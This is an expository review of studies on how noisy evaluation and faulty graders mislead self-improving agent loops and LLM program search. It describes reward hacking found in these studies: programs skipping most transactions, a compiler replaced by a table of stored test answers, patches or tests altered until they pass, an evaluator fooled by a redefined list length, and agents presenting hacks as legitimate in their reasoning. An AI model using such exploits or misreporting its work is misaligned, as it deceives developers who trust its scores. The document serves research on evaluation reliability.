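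Suppose a loop scores ten equally good variants, and each score has a standard deviation of 4.5 percentage points from run to run. The winner's score will then exceed its true score by an average of 1.54 standard deviations, or about 7 points. What happens to this bias in later rounds depends on whether the loop scores the winner again.

If the loop keeps the winner's recorded score, later variants have to beat a score inflated by luck. Suppose the winner's true quality is 60 and its recorded score is 67. A new variant with a true quality of 63 has only a 19% chance of replacing it. The recorded best score can never fall, but the loop may stall because it rejects most real improvements.

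If the loop rescores the current variant every round, the comparison is fair, but each round can introduce a new error. When the two variants are equally good, the loop accepts the new one half the time, and its measured lead in those rounds averages 5.1 points. A developer who added up these leads would record about 2.5 points of progress per round even though the variants had not improved.

Quality can even decline. Suppose a share p of proposed changes raise true quality by δ and the rest lower it by δ, and the loop chooses the better of the old and new variants with probability a. The average change per round is

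δ[pa − (1 − p)(1 − a)] = δ(p + a − 1)

Quality therefore rises on average only if p + a is greater than 1. With δ = 1 point and one score per variant, noise of 4.5 points gives a = 0.56. If 30% of the changes help, quality falls by about 0.14 points per round, even though the loop picks the better variant more than half the time. Averaging 16 scores per variant raises a to 0.74, which gives a gain of about 0.04 points per round. With 100 scores, the gain is 0.24 points.

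### Noise within a run and differences between runs

In *The Resolution Hypothesis*, Zeng, Lan and colleagues (2026) measured these effects in loops that rewrite an agent's prompts, skills, memories or tool code while leaving its language model unchanged. They define an evaluation's *resolution* as the smallest true improvement it can reliably distinguish from noise. They hypothesize that such loops stall because they can't identify the better variants, not because the language model fails to propose any.

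They split the variance of a reported score into two parts:

Var(score) = σ² + τ²

The evaluation noise, σ², is the variance in scores across repeated evaluations of the same variant. The run-to-run variance, τ², is the variance in the final variant's true quality across repeats of the whole loop from the start. Only σ² matters when comparing two finished variants, but both matter when comparing two methods, because each run of a method produces a different final variant.

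To estimate the two parts, Zeng and colleagues ran seven methods 1,030 times in total, using up to six language models on four benchmarks. They scored each final variant 8 or 16 times on held-out tasks. Evaluation noise was largest on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks for agents, where its standard deviation reached 4.5 points. The run-to-run standard deviation ranged from 0 to 12.3 points across all the benchmarks.

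These figures determine how many runs a fair comparison needs. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of Δ points at the 5% significance level, each method needs

N ≥ 2 × ((1.96 + 0.84)/Δ)² × (τ² + σ²)

runs. Across 171 results in nine papers, the proposed method led its strongest competitor by a median of 3.4 points. On Terminal-Bench, where the score of a single run typically has a standard deviation of about 4.1 points, detecting that difference takes 23 runs per method. The other three benchmarks need 5, 10 and 19. Yet only six of the 171 results averaged over more than one run, and none came with an estimate of variance.

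When Zeng and colleagues simulated a results table with one run per method, the best of four methods came first on Terminal-Bench 33% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. Scoring each final variant many times would reduce the number of runs needed on Terminal-Bench from 23 to about three, because most of the variance there is evaluation noise. On ALFWorld, a text game about household tasks, the number would fall only from 19 to nine, because the runs differ more from one another.

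### Choosing the better of two variants

Zeng and colleagues also tested the selection step separately. They had a language model write 100 *skills*, or instruction documents for an agent, and ran an agent with each skill at least eight times on each of 11 Terminal-Bench tasks. They selected skills using only the first run and estimated each skill's true quality from the rest. Choosing by test result picked the better of two skills 49.7% of the time (±1.9 points). The selection rules from two published methods, SkillOpt-Lite and GEPA, used two runs and were right 48.6% of the time. Language models that judged the full record of the agent's work did no better, at 45.4% to 49.0%.

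A result near chance is unsurprising when a selector sees so little. If two variants pass a task with probabilities p₁ and p₂, where p₁ is higher, and the selector breaks ties at random, one run of each identifies the better variant with probability

½ + (p₁ − p₂)/2

A variant that passes 5 percentage points more often therefore wins only 52.5% of the time. Loops normally add up results over a set of validation tasks, so they have more information than the selectors had in this test.

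That extra information still wasn't enough in actual loops. Zeng and colleagues examined eight runs of SkillOpt-Lite and eight of GEPA with each of two language models. The loops scored each variant once on 18 Terminal-Bench validation tasks, and those scores showed gains of 6.9 to 9.0 points. When the researchers ran every variant about eight more times on the same tasks, the results ranged from a 3.2-point loss to a 0.4-point gain.

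Noise alone could produce most of the recorded gain. The typical noise on the 53 held-out tasks was 3.5 to 4.0 points, which corresponds to about 6 to 7 points on 18 similar tasks. SkillOpt-Lite ran for three rounds on this benchmark, producing three successors to its starting variant. If all four variants were equally good, the best score would be about one standard deviation above the average, so the loop would record a gain of 6 or 7 points.

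Selection errors also made the runs diverge. All runs of a method began with the same variant, but by the last round the standard deviation of true quality across runs was 2 to 5 points, depending on the method and model. One run may therefore end several points ahead of another because of luck in selection.

In a further test of SkillOpt-Lite with 16 evolution runs, reducing selection noise by averaging 16 validation runs per task instead of using one raised the average final test score from 61.4% to 64.4%. With only one validation run, an ordinary variant sometimes got a very high score by chance, and later variants could not beat it, so the loop stalled within four rounds. Averaging removed many of these false peaks but required 16 times as many validation runs.

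### Useful variants that selection missed

Language models may still be able to propose improvements despite these results. Zeng and colleagues had a model write another 100 skills and ran each one 16 times on ten tasks that were not used in writing them. The average success rate was 49.2%. Picking the best skill for each task gave an estimated 61.8%, but the same procedure would have given 58.4% if all 100 skills were equally good, so much of the increase was winner's bias. The remaining 3.4 points are evidence that some skills really were better on particular tasks.

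The evidence that any one skill helped across all ten tasks is weaker. The best skill scored 57.5% overall, 8.3 points above the average skill. But a skill's average over 160 runs has a standard deviation of up to about 4 points, so the best of 100 identical skills could score as much as 10 points above the average by chance.

Whether selection is the main bottleneck also depends on how large the available improvements are. If language models proposed changes worth 20 points, even a noisy evaluation would usually identify them. Zeng and colleagues accept that either larger improvements or finer measurement would help. Their selection experiments used only Terminal-Bench. They leave open whether the same limit applies to program search, where the evaluator can often rerun a deterministic program with little compute.

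### How many games each decision uses

*What Survives Self-Evolution* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence on which damaging edits get past a noisy selection step. The study tests whether a hidden ownership mark survives when someone copies an agent and has a loop rewrite it. The agent plays ALFWorld and wins about 88% of its games. In each round, GEPA proposes a change and accepts it only if the new variant wins more games than its parent in a small batch.

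Some edits broke the agent's tool file so that it no longer loaded, which lowered the success rate by 12.7 points. With three games per decision, GEPA accepted these edits as readily as others:

| Games per decision | Accepted edits that broke the tool file | Accepted edits that kept it working |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 of 9 | 36 of 87 |
| 10 | 0 of 12 | 29 of 74 |

The numbers are small, and the p-value for the ten-game result rises from 0.023 to 0.30 after correction for all the tests in the paper. But the result is in the direction that probability theory predicts. If games are independent, a harmless but useless edit has about a 23% chance of acceptance with three games and 36% with ten. An edit that breaks the tool file has about a 15% chance with three games and 14% with ten. In this range, more games help mainly by letting through more harmless edits. With only three games, the parent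 wins all of them 69% of the time, and then no edit can beat it.

Smaller losses are harder to filter out. The tool file included a table of likely places to find each object, which raised the success rate by 4.6 points. Accepted edits removed or damaged this table much less often with ten games than with three. But 18 of the 31 deletions proposed at ten games also broke the file, and GEPA rejected most deletions of another table in the same file, even though that table had no measurable value. Li and colleagues conclude that selection mostly filtered out the other damage that came with the deletions.

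Even with 30 games, GEPA accepted edits that deleted the table 0.65 times as often as edits that kept it, but the interval, 0.31 to 1.17, includes 1, so it may not have filtered out deletions. The final choice, based on 40 validation games, did more to protect the table. None of the 26 accepted edits leading to the selected agents had removed it.

A loop can decide how many games to play as results come in. *PACE* (2026) proposes an acceptance test that compares the new variant with the current one on the same tasks and collects pairs of results until the evidence is strong enough. The test is *anytime-valid*, meaning that the probability of a false acceptance stays within a chosen limit even if the loop checks the evidence after every pair. The limit applies to each decision, not to the whole run, so with a 5% limit, a loop that tests 100 variants, none of them an improvement, may still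 accept up to five on average.

### Reusing one test set for many choices

Running each test more times averages out the luck in individual runs, but not the luck in which tests the set contains. A finite test set may happen to suit a particular variant, and a loop that reuses the set can select for this accidental fit even if every test gives the same result each time.

Reuse does little harm if the developer chooses all the variants before seeing any results. For k such variants and n independently drawn tests, the probability that any variant's score differs from its true average by more than ε is at most

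2k × exp(−2ε²n)

With 4,000 tests, the 95% margin of error is at most 2.1 percentage points for one variant and 3.6 points for a thousand variants at once. These bounds no longer apply when choices are *adaptive*, meaning later variants depend on earlier scores.

*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) shows how much adaptive reuse can inflate a score. In a machine learning competition, participants submit predicted labels, and a public leaderboard scores them against n hidden labels. If each label is yes or no, a participant can submit k random lists of labels, keep those that score at least 50%, and take a majority vote of the kept lists for each item. With 1,000 lists and 4,000 hidden labels, this vote scores about 61% on the leaderboard but still only 50% on new items. The excess grows roughly with √(k/n). A loop that combines parts of its highest-scoring variants may accidentally inflate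 its score in a similar way.

Blum and Hardt's remedy, the *Ladder*, reveals less about the hidden labels:

1. It scores each new submission but does not immediately publish the score.
2. If the score beats the best published one by more than a set margin, it publishes the new score, rounded to a multiple of the margin.
3. Otherwise it publishes the old best score again.

With a margin of 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, the published score can improve only about 100 times, however many submissions there are. This limits how much a participant can learn about the hidden labels, and so how many different sequences of submissions the feedback can produce. Blum and Hardt apply the bound for fixed choices to every submission in every possible sequence. They prove that with a suitable margin, the error in the best published score is, with high probability, at most of order (log(kn)/n)^(1/3). This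 bound depends on the number of submissions only through its logarithm, rather than its square root.

The guarantee covers only the best score so far and assumes that each participant has one account. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) found that if a participant has M accounts, the number of test items needed to keep the error below ε grows roughly as M/ε³.

Adaptive reuse isn't always harmful in practice. When Blum and Hardt applied the Ladder to 1,785 submissions from a real competition, the rankings hardly changed, because there had been little overfitting to correct. They suggest that people who use a leaderboard only to check whether a new submission is clearly better are already doing what the Ladder does.

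A loop's acceptance rule can have the same effect if its margin is large enough. In Zeng and colleagues' runs on SpreadsheetBench, a set of spreadsheet-editing tasks, SkillOpt-Lite accepted a change if it raised the validation score by at least 2 points. But the validation set had only 39 tasks, so one extra success added 2.6 points, enough for the change to be accepted.

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, offer a more general method called *Thresholdout*. The developer can use one dataset freely but can consult the held-out set only through an algorithm, which handles each question as follows:

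1. It calculates the average score on both sets.
2. If the two averages differ by less than a threshold, to which it adds random noise, it reports the average from the open set. The developer learns only that the two roughly agree.
3. Otherwise it reports the held-out average with some random noise added and deducts one from a budget, B. When the budget reaches zero, it stops answering.

The noise prevents the developer from learning much about any one held-out item. Dwork and colleagues prove that, with high probability, every answer is within a chosen tolerance of the truth until the budget runs out. The number of questions can grow exponentially with the size of the held-out set, but the number that expose overfitting can grow only roughly with the square of that size. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) describes this as the method's main restriction.

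To test Thresholdout, Dwork and colleagues generated 10,000 random attributes and random yes/no labels, so no classifier could have a true accuracy above 50%. They selected attributes that correlated with the labels in both the training and held-out sets, each with 10,000 items, and combined 500 of them into a classifier. With ordinary reuse of the held-out set, the classifier appeared to be more than 63% accurate on both sets. Thresholdout prevented this overfitting and, in a second experiment, still allowed the procedure to find real correlations.

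The proven guarantee needs far more data than this experiment used. For 1,000 questions, a budget of ten, a tolerance of 5 points and 95% confidence, the proof requires about 70 million held-out items. Dwork and colleagues say the proof's parameter values are not meant for direct use. For a benchmark with a few hundred tasks, the method is best seen as a sensible way to limit feedback, without a useful numerical guarantee.

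### Large gains from faults in the evaluation

The Ladder and Thresholdout assume that every test gives the right verdict. Zeng and colleagues found that this assumption often failed where loops had made their largest gains, of 10 to 40 points. Such gains are too large to be noise, so the researchers audited twelve benchmarks with three language models, looking for *evaluation shortcuts*, single behaviours that an evaluation rewards on most of its tasks.

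For each gain, they first identified the rule in the evolved instructions that seemed most responsible and added only that rule to the original agent. Across the 27 combinations of model and benchmark with a reported gain above 3 points, this rule, usually a single sentence, recovered a median of 90% of the gain. They then repaired the evaluations and rescored the same evolved variants, and the median gain fell from 17.6 points to 0.8.

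The scores for one of the models, GPT-5.4 nano, show what the repairs changed:

| Benchmark | Fault in the evaluation | Score before and after evolution | Same comparison after repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpreadsheetBench | Formulas counted as empty cells | 33.5 → 64.6 | 58.0 → 64.7 |
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | Only a bare whole number counted as an answer | 32.0 → 87.3 | 85.8 → 87.7 |
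| LiveMathematicianBench (research mathematics) | One option was correct whenever it appeared | 29.0 → 56.1 | 49.6 → 47.9 |

In the first two cases, the repair mainly raised the original agent's score. The old evaluation had rejected correct work because of its format, and the loop had found the accepted format. In the third case, which is more serious, 85 questions had an answer option stating that another option was correct but a stronger result could be proven. This option was the right answer every time, so an agent could choose it without doing any mathematics. The repaired scores for this benchmark exclude those questions.

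Some of the large gains in the audit did not come from faults. On HotpotQA, where agents answer questions by combining information from several articles, gains of 5 to 8 points remained after the repair because the evolved agents found more of the relevant articles. On ALFWorld, two methods gained 16 to 32 points, mostly because the original agent remembered only its last two steps. Changing that setting alone raised the score by 29 points in one run. A noisy loop can therefore find large gains from either better work or a faulty evaluation.

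The one-rule test doesn't show that the other instructions were worthless, because Zeng and colleagues chose each rule after reading the evolved instructions. It shows only that the rule was enough to produce most of a gain. On LiveMathematicianBench, the rule recovered at most 51% of the gain because models often failed to follow it. The evolved instructions repeated the rule's advice and gave reasons for it, which made the models more likely to use the shortcut.

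### Telling noise from a systematic error

A developer who suspects that a high score is misleading can repeat the measurement, but what that reveals depends on what changes between measurements:

| Check | Exposes luck in individual runs | Exposes luck in which tests were chosen | Exposes an error in the oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run the same tests again | Yes | No | No |
| Run new tests with the same grading rules | Yes | Yes | No |
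| Grade the same outputs with a different oracle | No | No | Yes, unless both share the error |

The Terminal-Bench gains disappeared when Zeng and colleagues reran the same tests, so noise explains them. But the SpreadsheetBench gains remained large over 16 repeated evaluations because the grader treated formulas as empty every time. The researchers exposed this error by recalculating the formulas before grading. Testing more spreadsheet tasks with the old grader would only have measured the false gain more precisely.

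Checks for noise should also leave out the score that led the loop to choose the variant. In the example with ten equally good variants, averaging the winner's original score with one new score still overstates its quality by about 3.5 points, a bias that the new score alone doesn't have.

If the oracle is wrong, reducing noise makes its systematic errors easier for the loop to find. With the original SpreadsheetBench grader, writing values instead of formulas raised the score by about 30 points, and all eight runs of SkillOpt-Lite with GPT-5.4 nano found this behaviour. The repaired grader still rewarded it by about 6 points, because the recalculation software did not support some functions. That amounted to two or three successes on the 39 validation tasks, and only 2 of the 12 variants evolved with the repaired grader kept the behaviour. More of them would probably have kept it if the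 evaluation had been less noisy.

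## Search that finds gaps in the evaluator

Zeng and colleagues repaired faulty benchmarks and found that a grading fault can add tens of points to an evolved agent's score. Loops that evolve programs find similar gaps, and later variants can inherit the exploits.

### How one exploit takes over a population

Many current program-search systems follow the design of AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system in which language models repeatedly edit a program and an evaluation function scores each edit. An exploit can spread through such a system as follows:

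1. The loop picks a parent from its stored programs, favouring high scores.
2. A language model edits the parent.
3. The evaluator scores the new variant. If the edit drops a requirement that the evaluator does not check, and dropping it raises the score, the variant outranks honest work.
4. The loop stores the variant and, because of its score, often picks it as a parent.
5. Most edits change only part of a program, so many of the offspring keep the exploit and score about as well.

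Suppose one edit in 1,000 creates an exploit by chance. Then 200 independently written variants would contain 0.2 exploits on average. But suppose a loop takes 70% of its parents from its top scorers, and 80% of an exploit's offspring are also exploits. Once exploits fill the top ranks, at least 56% of new variants are exploits. If this happens after 50 variants, the next 150 will include about 84 exploits.

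Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada (2026), in *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents*, warn that a single exploit with an inflated score can make the rest of a search meaningless. Many systems divide their programs into "islands" that evolve separately, so that the search doesn't settle too early on one solution. This may not help against an exploit, because these systems also periodically copy top scorers between islands, including any exploit whose inflated score puts it among them.

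### A scheduler that skipped 99 of every 100 transactions

*Evolution or Illusion?* (Oved, Pony et al., 2026) compared three evolutionary search strategies, OpenEvolve, EvoX and AdaEvolve, on five optimisation tasks. Published comparisons usually rely on one to three runs of each strategy. This paper used 40 independent runs, or *seeds*, of each strategy on each task. Each seed ran for 200 iterations, with GPT-5 mini writing the edits.

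In one task, a program had to order database transactions so that they finished quickly. The task had three workloads of 100 transactions each. The score was 1,000,000/(1 + makespan), where the makespan is the time the schedule takes. A validity check examined the transaction numbers in the program's list but did not verify that all 100 were there, so a program could improve its score by leaving transactions out.

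| Strategy | Best score from 40 seeds | Makespan | Transactions scheduled |
|---|---|---|---|
| EvoX | 4,386 | 227 | 300 of 300 |
| OpenEvolve | 4,973 | about 200 | about 255 of 300 |
| AdaEvolve | 21,277 | 46 | 3 of 300 |

AdaEvolve's best program scheduled one transaction from each workload and skipped the other 99 in each. Its score was about four times any earlier result, and the evaluator marked it fully valid. OpenEvolve's best program completed two workloads and dropped about 45 transactions from the third. It beat EvoX by 13%. This smaller omission is arguably more dangerous because a lead of that size looks like ordinary progress.

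Only two of AdaEvolve's 40 seeds skipped 99 transactions per workload, but they also inflated its average score per seed. AdaEvolve had the highest average at 4,766, ahead of EvoX (4,255) and OpenEvolve (4,229). If both exploits scored about 21,277, the other 38 seeds averaged about 3,900, which would have put AdaEvolve last.

Oved and colleagues kept these programs in their results so that the scores would remain comparable with earlier work. In a follow-up, *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* (Oved, Pony and colleagues, 2026), the team audited the best programs by rerunning them and crediting each seed only with its best complete schedule. They also compared evolution with 8,000 programs that the model had written independently from the task description. AdaEvolve's best score was 5.06 times the best independent score before the audit, and 1.02 times after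 it, with both methods given the same number of tokens. Nearly all of AdaEvolve's apparent advantage on this task had come from the exploit.

The audit also measured the inheritance of exploits. In the worst seed, the 69 highest-scoring programs had different code but all used the same exploit, and more than a third of the seed's candidates scored at that level. In three seeds, exploits filled the whole upper part of the archive, so Oved and colleagues had to exclude those seeds.

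The ratio of 5.06 implies that the best independent program scored about 4,200, so none of the 8,000 can have used AdaEvolve's exploit. AdaEvolve also produced 8,000 programs, and two of its seeds found the exploit. Two discoveries against none could easily be chance, so these figures don't show that evolution is better at finding exploits. The clearer difference is that a loop makes dozens of copies of an exploit after finding it, which independent sampling doesn't do.

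A second exploit appeared in Cloudcast, a task about sending data between cloud servers at low cost. The simulator calculated the price from network data that the program submitted, so a plan could deliver everything at a fraction of the true cost. One such program was EvoX's top scorer, and removing it cut EvoX's lead over independent sampling from 8% to 5%. Rerunning the program gave the same false price. Oved and colleagues caught the exploit only by comparing the submitted network with the real one.

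The other three tasks suggest that the evaluator matters more than the search strategy. The scorer for PRISM, a task about scheduling work on language-model servers, also accepts programs that skip most of the work. Oved and colleagues filtered these out using coverage figures in the logs. Without the filter, an exploit would have won under all three strategies. The scorers for the two mathematical tasks check the submitted constructions directly, and the audit reports no exploits there.

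### Why more seeds expose gaps as well as more iterations

A search can be *wide*, with many seeds, or *deep*, with many iterations per seed. If every variant is equally likely to be an exploit, the chance of finding at least one depends only on the total number of variants. With an average of two exploits per 8,000 variants, that chance is about 86% for either 40 seeds of 200 iterations or one seed of 8,000 iterations, but only 5% for a single seed of 200 iterations.

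This explains how a fault can survive in a benchmark that many researchers use. Two of AdaEvolve's 40 seeds found the extreme exploit, so a study using three of those seeds, picked at random, would have had a 15% chance of revealing it. With ten seeds the chance would have been 44%, and with twenty, 76%.

In real searches, the chance that a new variant is an exploit changes during a run. AdaEvolve's best score on the scheduling task needed only 40 iterations, which suggests that both seeds had found the exploit by then. If discovery had been equally likely at every iteration, the chance of both seeds finding it in the first fifth of a run would be 4%. The gap was probably easiest to reach from programs close to the starting point. If so, new seeds were a better way to find it than longer runs. Longer runs help more when an exploit needs several edits in sequence, or when the search favors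 it only after legitimate improvements have run out.

Width and depth also differ in how far an exploit spreads. Seeds do not share programs, so an exploit in one seed does not affect the others until someone picks the best result overall. Within a long run, the search also builds later variants from the program that contains the exploit.

### Deliberate exploits, accidents and unfinished work

A wrong program can get a high score for three reasons. In a *deliberate exploit*, the generator targets the evaluator, for example by storing the answers to the visible tests. In an *accidental exploit*, an edit unintentionally opens a gap in the evaluator. *Unfinished work* is a real attempt at the task that lacks something the tests did not check. The loop selects programs by score alone, so it does not distinguish between these cases.

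A language model stores intermediate results, called keys and values, for every token of its prompt. This KV cache takes up a lot of memory, so engineers write eviction policies that discard the less useful entries. In *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution*, Poudel, Wu and colleagues (2026) used OpenEvolve to search for better policies, scoring each by how well a model handled long prompts with the reduced cache.

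In two of four runs, the best policy kept the entire cache on a test that required it to discard 88%. An edit had removed the few characters that cut the ranked list of tokens to the permitted length, and the evaluator did not count how many tokens the policy kept. Each policy scored 95.6, compared with 95.7 for the model with the full cache, so it seemed to have discarded most of the cache with little effect on the score.

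After Poudel and colleagues restored the missing characters, one policy scored 68.2, close to several existing methods, and the other scored 27.0. The exploit had hidden this difference because a policy that keeps every token gets the same score however badly it ranks them. Selection can then no longer favour a better ranking, so an exploit can stop progress on the task even in programs that still contain legitimate code for it.

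The same fault appeared again in a run of 1,500 iterations, where policies had to discard 83% of the cache. At iteration 1,073, the best program was genuine and scored 90.7, within about half a point of the best policy that Poudel and colleagues had found by other means. By iteration 1,264, a program that kept the whole cache had replaced it, scoring 95.6. The exploit came from a different island, so it did not descend from the genuine program. The search did not retain the genuine program. Two parallel runs stalled, so nobody knows how often this would happen.

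The edit changed code that Poudel and colleagues had marked as off limits. But OpenEvolve did not enforce the markers, and its standard prompt did not mention them, so the language model had no indication that the edit broke a rule. Leaving out part of an expression is an ordinary programming mistake. In normal development someone would have fixed it, but the loop selected the program containing it as the best of the run.

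A generator's innocent explanation of an exploit is weak evidence that the exploit was accidental. In the coding experiments in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026), agents submitted code containing a reward hack while their written reasoning omitted the hack or presented it as legitimate or preventive. The model still recognised the mechanisms as reward hacks but rationalised them when it assessed its own actions.

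### Programs whose features work only separately

In the largest study of this kind, most of the wrong programs were unfinished. In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) had coding agents build 30 systems from written specifications, ranging from a JSON parser (about 1,500 lines in the reference version) to an operating system kernel (about 110,000 lines). The agents could see and run one set of tests, which mostly checked single features. A held-out set tested the features in combination. For example, the visible tests for a database checked joining tables and grouping rows separately, while a held-out test required both in one query.

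Zhao and colleagues define the *reward hacking gap* as the visible pass rate minus the held-out pass rate. By this definition, any positive gap counts as reward hacking, whether deliberate or not.

They made about 2,000 runs with three agent programs: Codex, Claude Code and OpenCode. An outer loop controlled how each agent revised its work. *AIDE* keeps a tree of programs and usually extends the one with the highest visible score. *Linear* revises a single program repeatedly and returns the last version. *Autoresearch* also follows a single line of revisions, but keeps the version with the best visible score.

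Visible pass rates were close to 100% in most settings, while held-out rates varied widely. For Claude Code, the gap between the two was roughly 43 to 48 points under all three strategies. No strategy had a reliably smaller gap than the others. AIDE gave the best held-out results for Codex but the largest gap for OpenCode, and Autoresearch had the largest gap for Codex.

The gap tended to be larger on bigger tasks. The worst gap was 21 points for tasks with fewer than 10,000 lines of reference code and 100 points for those above 25,000 lines. *SpecBench* reports that the 90th-percentile gap grew by 27 points for every tenfold increase in code size (28 in the abstract). Code size accounts for only about a fifth of the variation (R² = 0.21).

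Part of the increase may come from thinner testing, because a fixed number of tests covers less of a larger program. The short tasks average 53 visible tests for 5,100 lines of reference code, or about ten per thousand lines. The long ones average 54 tests for 45,600 lines, or just over one per thousand. The trend therefore doesn't show that long tasks make agents more inclined to cheat.

More search did not close the gap. The typical gap stayed above zero throughout. It grew late in the search under AIDE and Linear but was flatter under Autoresearch. The worst cases persisted to the end and often became worse.

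Zhao and colleagues found a steeper rise in an earlier study, in which agents optimised programs for graphics processors. The visible measure was the speed-up of one operation on its own, and the hidden measure was the speed of training a whole model with it. After 10 steps, the success rate was 26.4 percentage points higher on the visible measure than on the hidden one. After 100 steps, the difference was 57.8 points.

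That measure counts some real improvements as reward hacking. If an operation takes up 2% of training time, making it twice as fast shortens training by only 1%, which timing noise can easily hide. Other cases were clearly worse, such as programs that ran fast only on a narrow set of input shapes.

The earlier study also tested whether agents could detect their own reward hacking by having the model periodically review the search history in some runs. On the graphics tasks, a review after 15% of steps lowered the hacking rate from 78.5% to 61.5%, but reviews after 10% or 20% of steps did not lower it. On a set of algorithm problems, a review after every apparent improvement raised the rate from 44.1% to 64.8%. The benefit at 15% may not be dependable, since it is hard to see why 10% and 20% would not also work.

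### Whether stronger models exploit more or less

In *SpecBench*, stronger models, as measured by MMLU (a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge), had smaller gaps between visible and held-out test results, though even the strongest had a gap. All the models did about equally well on the visible tests, but the weaker ones passed fewer held-out tests.

Ishibashi and colleagues found that more capable models exploited the evaluator more often. They counted programs that exploited the scoring function in a task that required fitting 26 circles into a square to maximize the sum of their radii.

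These findings are compatible because they come from measuring different things. Zhao and colleagues read a sample of programs and found few deliberate exploits but many features that failed to work together. A better programmer leaves fewer such faults, so the average gap shrinks. The same skill also makes it easier to notice a flaw in a scoring function and write code that exploits it. A falling average gap is therefore weak evidence about how often a model writes exploits.

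### A compiler replaced by a table of answers

In the most extreme *SpecBench* case, Codex had to write a C compiler. During an AIDE search, it produced a genuine 7,900-line compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones. Later in the search, it ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler and stored their outputs in a 2,900-line table. The new "compiler" recognised each of these programs and produced the stored output, so it passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones.

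AIDE chose a lookup table over a partly working compiler because the table scored 97% and the compiler scored 53%. The table stored another compiler's answers to the visible tests and could not compile anything new. A lookup table can pass any finite set of tests, and here an agent had actually written one. This is hard to explain as a mistake, and Zhao and colleagues treat it as a deliberate exploit.

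Their database case is more typical. Agents wrote separate code for joining tables, grouping rows and filtering groups, and each piece passed its own tests. But the pieces did not share information about columns, so a query that joined two tables and grouped by a joined column failed. One such program passed every visible test but only 35% of the held-out ones. Zhao and colleagues do not consider this deliberate. The 35% figure is rough because this task has only 11 held-out tests.

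### Whether the held-out tests are simply harder

Zhao and colleagues argue that a positive gap reflects gaming of the visible tests. Their argument runs as follows:

1. The specification already requires every combination in the held-out tests.
2. A program that meets the specification would therefore pass both sets.
3. So a program that passes the visible tests and fails the held-out ones has satisfied the tests without meeting the specification.

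A gap between the visible and held-out pass rates shows that the program is wrong, but not that optimising for the visible tests made it wrong. An honest programmer of limited skill would also produce a gap, because it is harder to get several features right together than one at a time. Suppose each feature works with probability 0.95, independently, and each visible test needs one feature while each held-out test needs five. The program then passes 95% of the visible tests and 0.95^5, or 77%, of the held-out ones. The gap is 18 points even if the programmer never saw a test. If each held-out test needs ten features, the gap is 35 points, so this could also explain why larger systems have larger gaps.

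A compiler that nobody had optimised for *SpecBench* offers a partial check. Claude Opus 4.6 had written it under human supervision, using a well-known collection of over 900 C programs as its tests. Zhao and colleagues ran it on their own tests:

| Compiler | Visible tests passed | Held-out tests passed | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, genuine attempt | 53% | 43% | 10 |
| Codex, stored answers | 97% | 0% | 97 |
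| Claude's compiler, not optimised for these tests | 97.8% | 83.3% | 14.5 |

Claude's compiler passed more than 97% of the combination tests on valid programs, about the same as its visible score. This supports the claim that the combinations are fair, since a good compiler can handle them. Nearly all its failures came from 61 tests that require the compiler to reject invalid C. The collection used to develop the compiler never tests for this, and the *SpecBench* visible tests cover only features of valid programs. So a gap of 14.5 points arose without any optimisation against the visible tests.

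The true gap for an unoptimised compiler may be larger. Of the 299 held-out tests, 150 come from the collection that Claude's compiler had already passed in full during development. If it passed all of those again, it passed about 66% of the other 149, which would make the gap about 31 points.

AIDE runs on the compiler task had a median gap of 55 points. Missing requirements could explain much of that, though a 186,000-line compiler written with human help is not closely comparable to what an agent produces in a few hours. Programs that the same agents wrote with the same effort, but without seeing the visible tests, would provide a better comparison. A small gap can also be misleading, since a compiler that does not work at all fails both sets of tests and has a gap of zero.

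The gap is therefore best read as a measure of how much visible tests overstate a program's quality, whatever the cause, and not of how often agents cheat. It is still useful to a developer who has only the visible tests.

### Revising a patch until a generated test passes

A gap can also come from tests that the system writes for itself. Bug reports rarely include a test, so many repair systems have a language model write one from the report and then revise the patch until it passes. Ahmed, Ganhotra and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Test Overfitting on SWE-bench*, measured how often this gives a wrong patch. They used existing tools to produce one patch and one test for each of 449 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, and checked the results with the benchmark's hidden tests. If a patch failed the generated test, a loop revised it up to 15 times.

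| Patches that passed the generated test | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| At the first attempt | 229 | 176 |
| Of these, wrong | 50 (21.8%) | 58 (33.0%) |
| Only after revision | 22 | 22 |
| Of these, wrong | 14 (63.6%) | 13 (59.1%) |
| All, wrong | 64 of 251 (25.5%) | 71 of 198 (35.9%) |

With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, most of the patches that passed only after revision were wrong. Revision may not have caused all these errors, because the loop worked only on tasks where the first patch had failed its test. These tasks were probably harder on average, which lowers precision even without overfitting. The loop also changed the test in four of the 22 cases, including one where it changed both the test and the patch, so a pass did not always mean that the code had improved.

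Eight of the 22 revised patches passed the hidden tests, but the net gain was only five tasks, because one of the eight tasks already had a correct patch and revision broke correct patches for two other tasks.

Withholding the generated test from the model did not solve the problem. When the model learned only whether its patch had passed, along with some extra information about the code, 13 of 18 newly passing patches were wrong. Without the extra information, 8 of 14 were wrong. These numbers are too small to rank the methods, but they show that a pass/fail result is enough to lead a loop to a wrong patch. Better tests helped much more: when Ahmed and colleagues revealed the hidden tests instead, only 13 of the 223 patches that passed them were wrong, because they broke behaviour covered by other tests.

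### What AlphaEvolve users report

Mathematicians using AlphaEvolve have run into the same problem on open research questions. In *Intentmaking and Sensemaking*, Bäuerle, Wagner and colleagues (2026) followed 11 of them through more than 2,300 experiments over three months. The paper defines "reward hacking" as any high score without useful progress towards the goal, deliberate or not, and calls it a frequent failure. One user reported that often, when they "thought it was doing well, it was cheating".

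AlphaEvolve cannot edit its evaluation function, but exploits are still possible because the function has to rely on some of what a program returns. One program returned a custom list type with a redefined length. An evaluator that checked the list's length then got a false value, even though the evaluator's own code was intact.

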